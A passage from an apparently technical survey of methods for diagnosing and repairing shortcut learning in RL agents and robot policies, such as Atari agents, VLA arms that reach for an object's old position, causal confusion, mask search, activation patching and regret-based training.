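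| Algorithm | Original | Black cars | Cars stopped | Cars stopped, "edge" version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C51 | 32 | 18 | 0 | 34 |
| PPO | 31 | 25 | 8 | 39 |
| IMPALA | 33 | 28 | 35 | 11 |
| i-DQN | 33 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| MDQN | 34 | 25 | 0 | 40 |

MDQN's score falls to almost nothing when the cars stop, but this drop doesn't by itself show that it relied on a shortcut. It is hard to name an object that the shortcut would have depended on. The chicken should be watching the cars, and nothing else on the road moved with them in training but separately from them in the test.

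In the other columns, MDQN still made 25 crossings with black cars, which are also unfamiliar, so general brittleness accounts for only part of the loss. It made 40 crossings in the "edge" version, more than in the original, so motionless traffic can't be the whole explanation either. IMPALA had the opposite pattern, with 35 crossings in one version and 11 in the other. The effect of stopping the cars evidently depends on where they stop and on the agent.

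One explanation is that some agents wait for a car to pass. In training, a car close to the chicken's path always moved on, so waiting worked. If the car never moves, the agent waits until time runs out. Such an agent responds to the right object but has learned a rule that works only for moving cars.

Each car in the game also moves at a fixed rate. Dillies and colleagues found, for instance, that two of the cars move at every step, while others move only every third or fourth frame. An agent can therefore tell a car's speed from its lane without tracking its motion. The lane would then be a stand-in for speed, because the two properties of the car are correlated.

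These explanations predict different behaviour in further tests:

| Explanation | Further test | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The agent waits for cars to pass | Stop one car just short of the chicken's path, then far from it | Stalls below that lane only when the car is near |
| The agent infers speed from the lane | Exchange the speeds of two lanes | Misjudges gaps in those two lanes and crosses the others normally |
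| The agent follows memorized timing | Keep the speeds but start the cars elsewhere | Sets off at the usual moments and gets hit |
| Any unfamiliar image disrupts the agent | Make a harmless change of similar size | Loses about as many crossings as with stopped cars |

HackAtari already has a version that reverses the order of the speeds on half the road, which is close to the test in the second row. In each test, the investigator would have to record where the chicken stops or gets hit, because the number of crossings could be the same under several of these explanations.

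### Robots that reach for a remembered place

Robots that follow written instructions make it easier to see what a policy goes for, because one can watch where the arm moves. Their policies are often vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that take camera images and an instruction and output movements. Developers usually build VLAs on models already trained on images and text. VLAs can perform many tasks, unlike the Atari agents, but they have similar problems.

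Many developers report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. Its test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for tiny shifts in where objects start. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes larger changes to the scenes and instructions, and evaluates three models that succeed over 90% of the time on the standard test.

In one task, the instruction is to put the salad dressing in the basket. When the researchers replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they took the dressing away, the arm closed its gripper on empty air. When they moved the dressing, the arm went to where the dressing used to be. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm made almost the same movement and picked up the dressing.

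The arm might have reached for the soup because it mistook soup for dressing, or because it went to the usual place regardless of what was there. The grasp at empty air supports the second explanation. These examples come from individual runs, but the success rates are consistent with them. For OpenVLA and π0, success fell to zero once the object had moved more than about 0.2 units in the simulator. A newer model, π0.5, still sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4 units. On one group of tasks, it succeeded 38% of the time after objects had moved, while the other two models never did.

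In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with seven kinds of change. Five of the models lost little performance when the team added unfamiliar objects to the scene, but performance dropped significantly when the target moved. The team concludes that the models had learned the objects' positions rather than what the objects are.

The largest drops came from changes to the camera and the arm's starting pose, not to objects. The model UniVLA's score fell from 95.2% to 4.3% when the camera moved, and π0's fell from 94.2% to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. π0 still scored 70.4% when the layout of objects changed, which included adding objects. Ranking possible causes by the size of the drop would therefore put the camera and the arm's pose far ahead of the objects, even though the robot could not be pursuing either one as a goal.

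A small drop can mislead as well. Rewording the instructions lowered the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA, only from 97.1% to 81.5%, largely because the model ignored the instructions rather than because it understood them. Its success hardly changed when Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all on the group of tasks that differ in which object to pick up. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and models tended to carry out the original task.

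### Telling the scene from the instruction

A robot may return to an object's old place because the scene looks familiar or because it associates the instruction with that place. Moving the object can't distinguish these explanations, since both predict that the robot will go to the old place. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, added a second test that can. They kept a familiar scene but asked for a different object in it, one that had been elsewhere in its own training scene.

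| Test | Policy follows the scene | Policy follows a remembered place for the named object | Policy finds the object by sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the named object with another | Goes to the old place | Goes to the old place | Goes to the object |
| Keep the scene, name another object | Goes to the place of the scene's usual task | Goes to where the named object stood in its own training scene | Goes to the object |

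Six models were tested on five tasks by recording where the gripper first closed. After the target object swapped places with another object, five models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the target's old position. The sixth, π0.5, also usually went to the old position, but it reached the target in 42 of 200 episodes.

Five of the six models had behaved almost identically in the swap test, but the second test split the six into two groups of three. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA went to the location of the scene's usual task regardless of the instruction. π0 and π0-FAST went to where the newly named object had been in training, and π0.5 usually did too.

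Recording where the gripper closes also helps distinguish between failures that have the same success rate. When objects were moved, SmolVLA scored 0% on two groups of LIBERO-PRO tasks. In one group, its gripper never closed on the right object. In the other, it closed on the right object 88.8% of the time, but the robot failed later in the task. Only the first result suggests that the arm was heading for the wrong thing.

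The drop in score also depends on how far an object moves. Zhang and colleagues moved three objects to new positions and left their old places empty. π0.5 reached every target that had moved less than 20 cm, 55% of those moved 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those moved further. For π0-FAST, the figures were 80%, 50% and 3%. Possibly the instruction brings the arm roughly to the object's old place, and its wrist camera then helps it make small corrections. A test that moves objects only a short distance could easily miss such a policy's dependence on the old place.

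### The same failure with different causes

Zhang and colleagues also examined the models' attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the processing of another part. They measured how much the words for an object attended to the part of the image that contained it. In π0.5, this attention followed a wine bottle to its new position, and the share of attention there rose from 0% to 30%. It did not follow the bottle in π0 or π0-FAST. All three models usually went to the bottle's old position, but only π0.5 seemed to have located the bottle.

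Attention, like saliency, doesn't show what the network does with the information. In π0.5, the instruction can reach the part that produces movements either directly or through the image part, which also takes in the instruction. To test what each route does, the researchers blocked one at a time and left the image and the instruction unchanged.

This test used a stricter count that excluded cases where the moved object happened to be in another task's usual place. By that count, the unaltered model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0. Blocking the direct route raised it to 64 and nearly halved the number of times the gripper closed at the old place.

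The model was evidently using sight to find the object, while the direct route pulled the arm towards the remembered place. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes. Both routes led to the same place there, so success in training did not reveal the conflict. In π0, the arm never reached the moved object with either block.

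Even within π0.5, the cause of a drop in success varied by object. The model's attention picked out cans of soup and packs of butter after they were moved, but showed little preference for the barbecue sauce when the instruction named it. A drop after the sauce is moved may therefore mean that the model can't locate it, whereas the same drop for butter means that the model locates the butter but something overrides that information.

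By late 2026, average scores on these tests had risen considerably. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success for its model across *LIBERO-Plus*'s seven kinds of change, 2.1 points more than π0.5, but adds that its method does not by itself solve changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements. π0.5 succeeds in 96.7% of the original LIBERO tasks but in 16.6% of those in which *LIBERO-PRO* swaps the object to be picked up. A newer benchmark, *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), reports changes relative to each policy's performance in unaltered conditions. This makes it easier to compare strong and weak policies, but a relative drop doesn't identify the cause any better than an absolute one.

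### Correlations between whole datasets

Robots can also learn correlations that no one would find by looking at a single scene. Developers often train general-purpose robot policies on collections of smaller datasets from different laboratories, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on one such collection of over a million episodes. When told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the smaller datasets, all three policies tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task that occurs only in another dataset.

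They explain this with a simple model. Suppose that two datasets of equal size share no object positions and no camera viewpoints, and that position and viewpoint are independent within each. Across the combined data, the normalized mutual information between position and viewpoint is

4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the entropies, in bits, of position and viewpoint within both datasets. The result is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when each determines the other. With one position and one viewpoint per dataset, C is 0 and the result is 1. With four equally common positions and four equally common viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the result is 1/3.

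More variety within each dataset weakens the correlation between viewpoint and position but never removes it, because the viewpoint still shows which dataset an episode came from, and so which positions are possible. Removing the correlation requires some overlap between the datasets.

A test on a real robot supports this. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot often carried out the first. The robot succeeded in 20% of such mismatched tests, and people who watched it rated its reliance on the viewpoint at 0.6. After the team added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, success rose to 75% and the rating fell to 0.

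This is unusually direct evidence about the cause, because the researchers created the correlation and then weakened it by changing the training data. They could not do the same for the policies that reached for the Coke. Those policies were trained on about 27 datasets that differ in robots, rooms, lighting, cameras and objects all at once. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not identify which of these differences the policies use.

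## Searching over the inputs a policy may use

With policies like those that reached for the Coke, an investigator may not know which object to suspect. Some methods therefore switch whole sets of inputs on and off to find the set that works best. Most of them come from imitation learning, in which a policy learns by copying an expert's recorded actions instead of from reward.

### A light on the dashboard

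*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from images that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts the recorded braking so well that the network learns to brake only when the light is on. When the network is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network fails to stop for pedestrians. A network trained with the dashboard covered drives well, although it has less information.

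This failure, now usually called causal confusion, can go undetected in tests on recordings. In driving results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, a policy that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't, but had about twice as many collisions (6.49 versus 3.38).

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists other cases. A driving policy that receives the car's speed may learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and a policy that receives its recent observations may learn to repeat its last action. Each case has needed its own fix or costly help from an expert during training, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. Some researchers blame feedback rather than causal confusion, meaning that a policy's own actions lead it into situations the expert's recordings don't cover.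 The two explanations overlap, because the brake light misleads the network only once the network controls the brake.

### One network for every mask

De Haan and colleagues represent each guess about the right inputs as a mask G, a list with a 1 for every input the policy may use and a 0 for every other. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ masks, too many to train a policy for each. They train a single network f instead:

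π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]).

Here X is the observation, and ⊙ multiplies each input by its entry in the mask, so a 0 in the mask erases that input. The network also receives the mask, which lets it distinguish an erased input from one whose value is zero. Training draws masks at random and adjusts the network to match the expert's actions under each mask.

Imitation error can't pick out the best mask, because masks that include the brake light fit the recordings at least as well as those that don't. The search therefore runs the policies:

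1. Give every input a weight of zero.
2. Draw a mask at random, favouring inputs with higher weights. The probability of a mask is proportional to exp(⟨w, G⟩), where ⟨w, G⟩ is the sum of the weights of the inputs that are on.
3. Run the policy with that mask for one episode and record its return.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the return from the mask, and use its coefficients as the new weights.
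5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then choose the most probable mask, which turns on every input with a positive weight.

Another version asks the expert instead of measuring returns. It collects situations by running policies with a mixture of masks, selects those in which the policies' actions differ most, and asks the expert for the right action in each. It then chooses the mask whose policy best matches the expert's answers.

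De Haan and colleagues tested both versions on five tasks after adding the previous action to the observation, as an extra number or a symbol on the screen. Both versions found the right mask in MountainCar, where a car has to rock its way up a hill, and Hopper, where a one-legged robot hops. Running the policies took tens of episodes, while GAIL, an imitation method that also practises in the environment, needed about 1,500 to do as well in Hopper. The mask search also needed far fewer expert queries than DAgger, which repeatedly asks an expert to label the situations a policy gets into. To reach the same rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

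In three Atari games, another network compressed the screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which served as the inputs. Running the policies removed the harm from the added symbol in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro. Asking the expert did not help in any of the games, perhaps because a policy that agrees more with an expert does not always earn more reward.

The search also works less well when one input mixes several variables. De Haan and colleagues rotated the three MountainCar inputs so that each contained some of the previous action. The return fell from −137 to −145 when the search relied on running the policies, and from −140 to −165 when it relied on asking the expert.

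### Why the search kept both paddles in Pong

De Haan and colleagues checked what the Pong mask had kept by giving random values to the inputs it turned off and redrawing the screen. The symbol for the previous action changed, but the ball and both paddles did not. The mask had therefore kept the opponent's paddle, which most of the agents in the frozen-opponent test relied on. The expert was a network trained with PPO, so it may have relied on that paddle too.

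This was not a mistake by the search's standard, because following the opponent doesn't lower the score in ordinary Pong. The opponent's paddle follows the ball no matter who is playing, whereas the brake light stops being a good guide as soon as the network drives. The search's result depends heavily on where the policies run, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a policy follows the opponent when it can see both objects, and that it scores as follows with each mask.

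| Inputs turned on | Ordinary Pong | Frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −21 | −21 |
| Ball | 17 | 17 |
| Opponent | 17 | −15 |
| Both | 17 | −15 |

If the search tries all four masks equally often in ordinary Pong, the regression gives the ball and the opponent a weight of 19 each, so the search keeps both. With a frozen opponent, the weights are 19 for the ball and −13 for the opponent, so the search drops the opponent. A search in CoinRun would likewise need levels with the coin away from the wall. Even there, no mask could remove a habit of running right, because that habit doesn't depend on seeing any object.

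### A robot with 153,600 switches

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the search to a simulated robot that picks up a red cube with one arm and passes it to the other. During the demonstrations, six irrelevant cubes lay in fixed places on the table. A standard policy called ACT completed the transfer in 89% of attempts with these cubes present, but in only 23% when they were removed. The version with a mask, Causal-ACT, succeeded in 96% of attempts with the cubes and 82% without them.

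Part of this gain came from training with random masks, not from the search. A random mask gave 48% without the extra cubes, twice ACT's rate. A mask with every entry on gave 2%, but this doesn't show that the extra inputs were harmful. The mask has 153,600 entries, each on half the time in training, so nearly every training mask had between 76,400 and 77,200 entries on, and the network was never trained on anything like a full mask.

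The search ran for 50 episodes, and their returns can't determine 153,600 separate weights. The mask it chose clearly worked better than a random one, but it isn't a reliable list of what matters in the scene. Chen and colleagues don't say whether the extra cubes were on the table during those episodes. If they weren't, the search selected the mask for its success in the test scene.

Chen and colleagues argue that the inputs needn't each describe a separate thing. Their proof shows that the expert's action is a well-defined function of its causes even when the inputs influence one another, but it doesn't guarantee that turning off an input removes only one object. In this experiment the irrelevant cubes never moved, so turning off the image features for their locations could have been enough to mask them. An irrelevant object that moved would be harder to mask.

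### Varying only the starting state

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, do without both the expert's answers and the reward. The experimenter sets the starting state of each demonstration at random, and the expert takes over from there. An input O stays on if some property S of the starting state satisfies two conditions:

- S is statistically related to O in the first frame.
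- S is statistically related to one of the expert's first few actions.

In their version of CartPole, where the expert balances a pole on a cart, a coloured square showed the previous action. The square's colour in the first frame was independent of the starting position of the cart and pole, so the test excluded the square from the policy's inputs. The start must be random, because otherwise a common cause could make the square's colour and the starting position vary together.

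Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, the test almost never turns off an input that the expert uses. The proof assumes, among other things, that the expert responds the same way throughout an episode and uses only inputs that reflect the real state of the system. In CartPole, the resulting policy did nearly as well as one trained with the square painted over by hand. A gap remained in Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, probably because the inputs did not cleanly separate the irrelevant signal.

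The method could settle the question in Pong if rallies began with the ball and the opponent at independent random heights. The first moves of an expert that followed the ball would depend on the ball's height but not the opponent's, so the test would drop the opponent from the inputs. An investigator could also run the test on an existing policy instead of the expert, to indicate which inputs that policy uses.

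### Comparing an agent with policies that lack a feature

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, start from an agent that someone has already trained by reinforcement learning. Their method has five steps:

1. Find critical states, in which the agent expects more future reward than in any state it could reach with one action.
2. Train a single network on several subsets of the features, using masks as de Haan and colleagues did, but learning from reward.
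3. In each critical state, set one feature to a different value. Keep only altered states that are new to the agent. At the threshold they chose, this means states it had visited at most once.
4. Run the agent and each subset policy for a few steps from the altered state.
5. Flag the state if the agent does much worse than one of the subset policies. The features which that policy lacks are the suspects.

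The comparison in step 5 prevents false positives when an altered scene is simply harder. If a scene can't be solved, the subset policies also fail, and the method flags nothing.

In one test, a taxi collects a passenger on a 5-by-5 grid and drives to a destination. Gajcin and Dusparic added a description of the passenger that correlated with the destination, then scrambled the destination during training so the agent had to rely on the description. The method found 16 critical states and tried about nine alterations of each. It flagged the four states in which the taxi had reached the destination and should drop off the passenger, and a policy without the description did much better in those states. It flagged none of the pick-ups, where the destination makes no difference.

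In the other test, an agent drove behind another car towards a traffic light. Gajcin and Dusparic scrambled the light's colour in training, so the agent copied the car in front. Of the two critical states, the method flagged the one in which the light was red and the car in front drove on. The better policy in that state ignored what the car in front was doing, but the agent needs this information in other states to avoid a collision. A single mask for the whole task, like the one de Haan and colleagues look for, would therefore be wrong in some states.

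When Gajcin and Dusparic retrained both agents to use the suggested features in the flagged situations, the method flagged nothing. In the traffic task, however, the retrained agent had also practised behind a car that sometimes ran red lights. That experience may have helped as much as the change of features.

Gajcin and Dusparic checked the critical states and decided which wider set of situations each flag applied to by hand. They also chose which subsets to train (four of a possible 32 for the taxi task and three of 64 for the traffic task), knowing which flaw they had planted. The results show that the method can confirm a flaw when the right subset is among the candidates, but whether it can find an unexpected flaw is untested.

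### Inputs a policy should use and inputs it does use

Searching for the best mask can't reveal what an existing policy relies on, because the search trains a new network without testing the old one. In CoinRun levels with the coin moved, a successful search would keep the coin and drop the wall, whether the existing policy followed the coin or the wall. ReCCoVER runs the existing agent, but it infers the suspect feature from the success of another policy. That inference could be wrong, because an agent that never used the passenger's description could still fail in the altered taxi scenes by ignoring the destination.

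Masking the existing network's inputs isn't a good solution either, because missing inputs may be as far outside its training data as the invisible opponent was for the Pong agents.

Researchers can instead edit activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes the most common technique, activation patching. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the position of a coin, and stores the activations. They then rerun it on one input, replacing the activations in one part of the network with those stored from the other input. If the output changes, that part carries information that affects the network's behaviour.

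Patching tests whether the network uses information such as the coin's position. In probing, a researcher trains a simple predictor to read that information from the activations. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) explains that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

### Editing the cheese inside a maze-solving network

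*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always within five squares of the top-right corner, horizontally and vertically. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances, including the distance from the split to the cheese, were enough to predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The network therefore seems to have both goals, and which one it pursues depends on the maze.

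About halfway through, the network represents the maze in 128 grids of 16 by 16 activations. Mini and colleagues noticed that 11 of these grids had high values where the cheese was. They replaced the 11 grids with those from another maze and looked at the network's most likely action at the fork. The action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place, so the grids affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location.

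They could also redirect the network by setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value, which often sent it towards the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they removed the cheese, chose a target square, and averaged the probability of each correct step on the direct route. In 13-by-13 mazes the average was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese to the target worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

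Some edits worked in only one direction. Mini and colleagues took the network's activations for a maze with cheese and subtracted those for the same maze without it. Removing this difference from the activations made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it a second time had no effect.

As with π0.5 and the butter, the network may encode where the intended object is while the agent still goes elsewhere. Moving the cheese is a simpler way to test only whether it affects behaviour, and it also captures effects through parts of the network that nobody has found.

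### Later work on activations

Researchers have since edited longer plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The edits add a learned pattern to the agent's activations for particular squares, to make it plan a longer route than necessary. An edit succeeds only if the agent then solves the level by that route, which is a stricter test than checking for a change in one action. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) notes that these tests used 200 handmade levels, and reports its own tests on 24,000 data points from difficult standard levels.

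If editing a network's activations doesn't change its action, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the object the edit targeted. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) patches a language model that navigates a grid, using activations from a grid in which either the agent or the goal has moved. Patching one layer never changed the model's action in 456 attempts, but patching all layers always did. The model evidently used the positions, but patching a single layer wasn't enough to override the others. Patching every layer is close to changing the input, so it reveals little more than moving the goal would.

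*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) examines models in which one part handles images and language and another produces movements. It replaces only the information passed from the first part to the second, then measures how far the robot arm's planned path shifts. An investigator could use this method to check whether a moved object's new position reaches the part that produces movements.

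### Tracing failures to demonstrations

Another approach looks for the training examples behind a failure. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes a method called Cupid, which first appeared in *CUPID* (2025). It estimates how a policy's success rate would change if training gave a particular demonstration slightly more weight:

Ψ(ξ) = average over rollouts τ of (R(τ)/H) · Σ Σ ψ((s′, a′), (s, a)).

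The sums run over every step (s′, a′) of the rollout τ and every step (s, a) of the demonstration ξ. The term ψ estimates how much more likely the policy would be to take action a′ in situation s′ if the demonstrated step had more weight in training. R is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and H is the number of steps. A demonstration that makes the actions in failed rollouts more likely therefore gets a low score. The method calculates ψ from the network's gradients, without retraining.

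In the Bookshelf experiment, a real robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing was on top of it and vertically if another book was. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but horizontal pulls appeared more often with a white background. The test always used a white background, and the policy often pulled horizontally when there was a book on top, and that book fell. The policy succeeded in 44% of attempts.

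Cupid gave low scores to horizontal pulls in front of a white background. After Agia removed the lowest-scoring half of the demonstrations and retrained the policy, the policy succeeded in 21 of 25 attempts (84%), up from 11 of 25 (44%). With so few attempts, the improvement could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 64 percentage points.

A rival method, Demo-SCORE, trains classifiers to distinguish the situations in successful rollouts from those in failed ones. It appeared to attribute failure to the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed but did not cause the wrong movement. Both methods used rollouts, but Cupid also used the policy's gradients to link the policy's actions to the training data.

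However, Cupid's scores don't identify misleading inputs, so a person has to notice that the low-scoring demonstrations share a white background. In another of Agia's experiments, a robot had learned to slide a bin under a shelf, and it failed every time after the bin's weight distribution changed. Cupid correctly gave higher scores to demonstrations of lifting the bin, although no visible cue had misled the policy. A low score therefore means that a demonstration contributed to failure, whether or not a misleading cue was the reason.

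### What each method costs

The table compares what the methods needed in these experiments.

| Method | Candidates | Runs or queries | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask search by running policies (de Haan and colleagues) | 2ⁿ masks | Tens of episodes in the simpler tasks | Demonstrations and the return of each run |
| Mask search by asking an expert (de Haan and colleagues) | 2ⁿ masks | 20 queries in one MountainCar test | Demonstrations and an expert on call |
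| Causal-ACT | 2^153,600 masks | 50 episodes | Demonstrations and the return of each run |
| Random starting states (Pfrommer and colleagues) | One decision per input | No runs of the new policy | Expert demonstrations from chosen starts, and the true starting state |
| ReCCoVER | 4 of 32 subsets, 3 of 64 | About 700 runs of three steps, about 110 of one step | A simulator with editable features, and the agent's reward estimates |
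| Activation patching | Each place in the network | One extra pass through the network per place | The network's activations |
| Cupid | Each demonstration | 25 rollouts on the real robot | The network's weights and its training data |

The figures for ReCCoVER are calculated from the number of altered scenes and policies, and exclude training the subset policies. Cupid needs few rollouts, but scoring a full set of demonstrations takes about as much computing as training the policy. Its scores become noisier with fewer rollouts.

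The regression needs to estimate only n weights, one for each input, however many masks are possible, because it treats each input's contribution as independent of the others. It can therefore fail when an input helps only in combination with another. With only a few objects, an investigator can avoid this problem by running every mask, since five objects give only 32.

Access to experts, demonstrations or the network itself is often the tighter limit. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may have no expert to query and no demonstrations to trace, which rules out expert queries and Cupid in its present form. If the policy's owner doesn't release the network, activation patching is impossible too, and an outside investigator can only change the scene and watch what the policy does.

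## Repairing a policy and testing it again

An investigator who can retrain a policy has one more way to check a diagnosis. If the policy failed because it relied on a correlated object, a new policy trained without that object should still play well when the correlation breaks. If the new policy fails in the same way, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete.

### Taking the opponent out of Pong

Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects given to SCoBots, their object-based agents, so that neither its position nor its distance from anything could reach the policy, and trained new agents. These averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for agents that received every object, with three training seeds each. The new agents could also play when the opponent was invisible. Delfosse and colleagues explain that an agent can win without seeing the opponent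 by returning steep shots that are hard to catch.

The design partly guarantees this result. An agent that never receives the opponent's position gets the same inputs whether or not the opponent is on the screen, so hiding the opponent can't disrupt the agent. The experiment does show that the ball and the agent's own paddle provide enough information to play well, so the earlier agents didn't need the shortcut.

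Delfosse and colleagues also removed colours, straight-line distances, several other inputs and two of the possible actions. A useful control would be to train agents without those inputs and actions but with the opponent left in. If the agents still failed when the opponent disappeared, the opponent would be the likely cause.

The repair is weak evidence about the original pixel-based agent, which nobody retrained. The frozen-opponent scores remain better evidence about pixel-based agents. One could repair the original agent by retraining it with the opponent painted out of every frame, or frozen in some of the games.

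In a second repair, Delfosse and colleagues kept the opponent among the inputs and added a reward for staying close to the ball's height. They report that these agents did not rely on the opponent. It isn't obvious why this worked, because the opponent's paddle is usually within a few pixels of the ball's height, so an agent that followed the paddle would have collected nearly as much of the extra reward. The extra reward also sped up early learning. Agents early in training made a winning shot about every 820 steps, compared with every 2,230 without it.

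### Masks that someone chooses

Deleting an input by hand is a hard mask. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents its own version, CausalPPO, which is ordinary PPO except that the policy and the critic receive only the features the designer has marked as relevant.

They tested it on three versions of the pole-balancing task CartPole. The policy needs four numbers that describe the cart and the pole. The team added eight more that were correlated with the best action during training but were random noise in the test. The highest possible score is 500.

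| Pole | Ordinary PPO, training → test | CausalPPO, training → test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 416 → 15 | 500 → 500 |
| Long | 460 → 23 | 487 → 487 |
| Heavy | 490 → 14 | 346 → 347 |

Ordinary PPO lost at least 95% of its score in each test. CausalPPO's scores had to stay steady because the test changed only inputs that its mask hid. With the heavy pole, CausalPPO did much worse than ordinary PPO in training, so a mask can make a task harder to learn even when the remaining inputs are sufficient.

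The main limitation of masking is that someone has to know which features are misleading, and the inputs have to represent those features separately from the rest. A mask also removes any useful information the object provides, so a Pong agent that can't see its opponent, for example, can't aim the ball away from it.

### Breaking the correlation often enough

Varying the training levels leaves every object visible and makes the wrong one less rewarding to follow. It is hard to know how many levels to vary. Varying 2% of them was enough to prevent most failures in CoinRun, but two of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes required around 10%. Training for much longer helped slightly in the maze with the cheese and the dish.

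Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, followed policies through this kind of training. They used a simplified version of the maze in which the cheese is usually in a corner, with an open 11-by-11 grid and no inner walls. In one run, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere in the rest. The policy went through three stages:

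1. It moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was.
2. It still moved only up or left, but passed through the cheese if it could.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

A repair that stops at the second stage could easily look successful. By a rough calculation, a second-stage policy reaches the cheese in about 29% of levels with random positions, and in every level where the cheese is above and to the left of the mouse.

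Elliott and colleagues explain these stages with a theory of an idealized learner that trades simplicity against performance. The learner switches from a simple policy to a more complex one after about n episodes, where

n / log n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret).

Regret is how far a policy's return falls short of the best possible. The second- and third-stage policies differ in regret only on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so halving the share of these levels halves the difference and slightly more than doubles the number of episodes needed. The theory describes a form of Bayesian inference, not PPO. The experiments support its broad prediction that regret drops suddenly as complexity rises, but they don't establish that the formula gives the right number of episodes for a real training run.

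### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a method that finds the informative levels during training. They define the regret of a policy π in a level θ as

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the average return. Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy that does best on whichever mix Λ is worst for it:

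min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ).

In CoinRun, a policy that runs to the wall has no regret when the coin is there and high regret when the coin is elsewhere, so the worst mix of levels would consist of those with the coin elsewhere.

They prove that if training ends within ε of this minimum, the policy's average return after deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever share of the new levels distinguish the two goals. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level optimally, so the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of the minimum therefore falls at most ε short of the best average return on its worst mix of levels, and so at most ε short on the mix in deployment. Ordinary training has no such guarantee when levels that distinguish the goals are rare.

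The theorem applies even if nobody knows the wrong goal in advance, but it assumes that training can produce the kinds of levels that occur in deployment and that the reward is correct in them. A slightly different bound holds if the policy sees only part of the level.

In practice, a program plays the adversary by choosing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such programs. PLR⊥ (robust prioritized level replay) samples levels, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains the policy only on stored levels. ACCEL also randomly edits its stored levels. To calculate regret, both need an estimate of the best achievable return in a level. One estimate is the highest return seen in that level during training. The other comes from an algorithm that solves the maze exactly, which is possible only in simple environments.

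The team compared both programs with ordinary training in the same three mazes, on 15-by-15 grids. In the keys-and-chests maze, ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while levels that separated the goals had 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of goal-separating levels in the underlying training mix ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with additional runs at zero and 100%. The final test used 256 goal-separating levels.

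In the corner maze, every regret-based method produced policies that followed the cheese when only 1% of levels separated the goals, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with exact best returns did well in all three mazes at every share above zero. The methods still failed in several cases:

- **Very rare levels:** the other combinations each had a share below which the policy pursued the wrong goal. PLR⊥ can only repeat levels that it has already come across.
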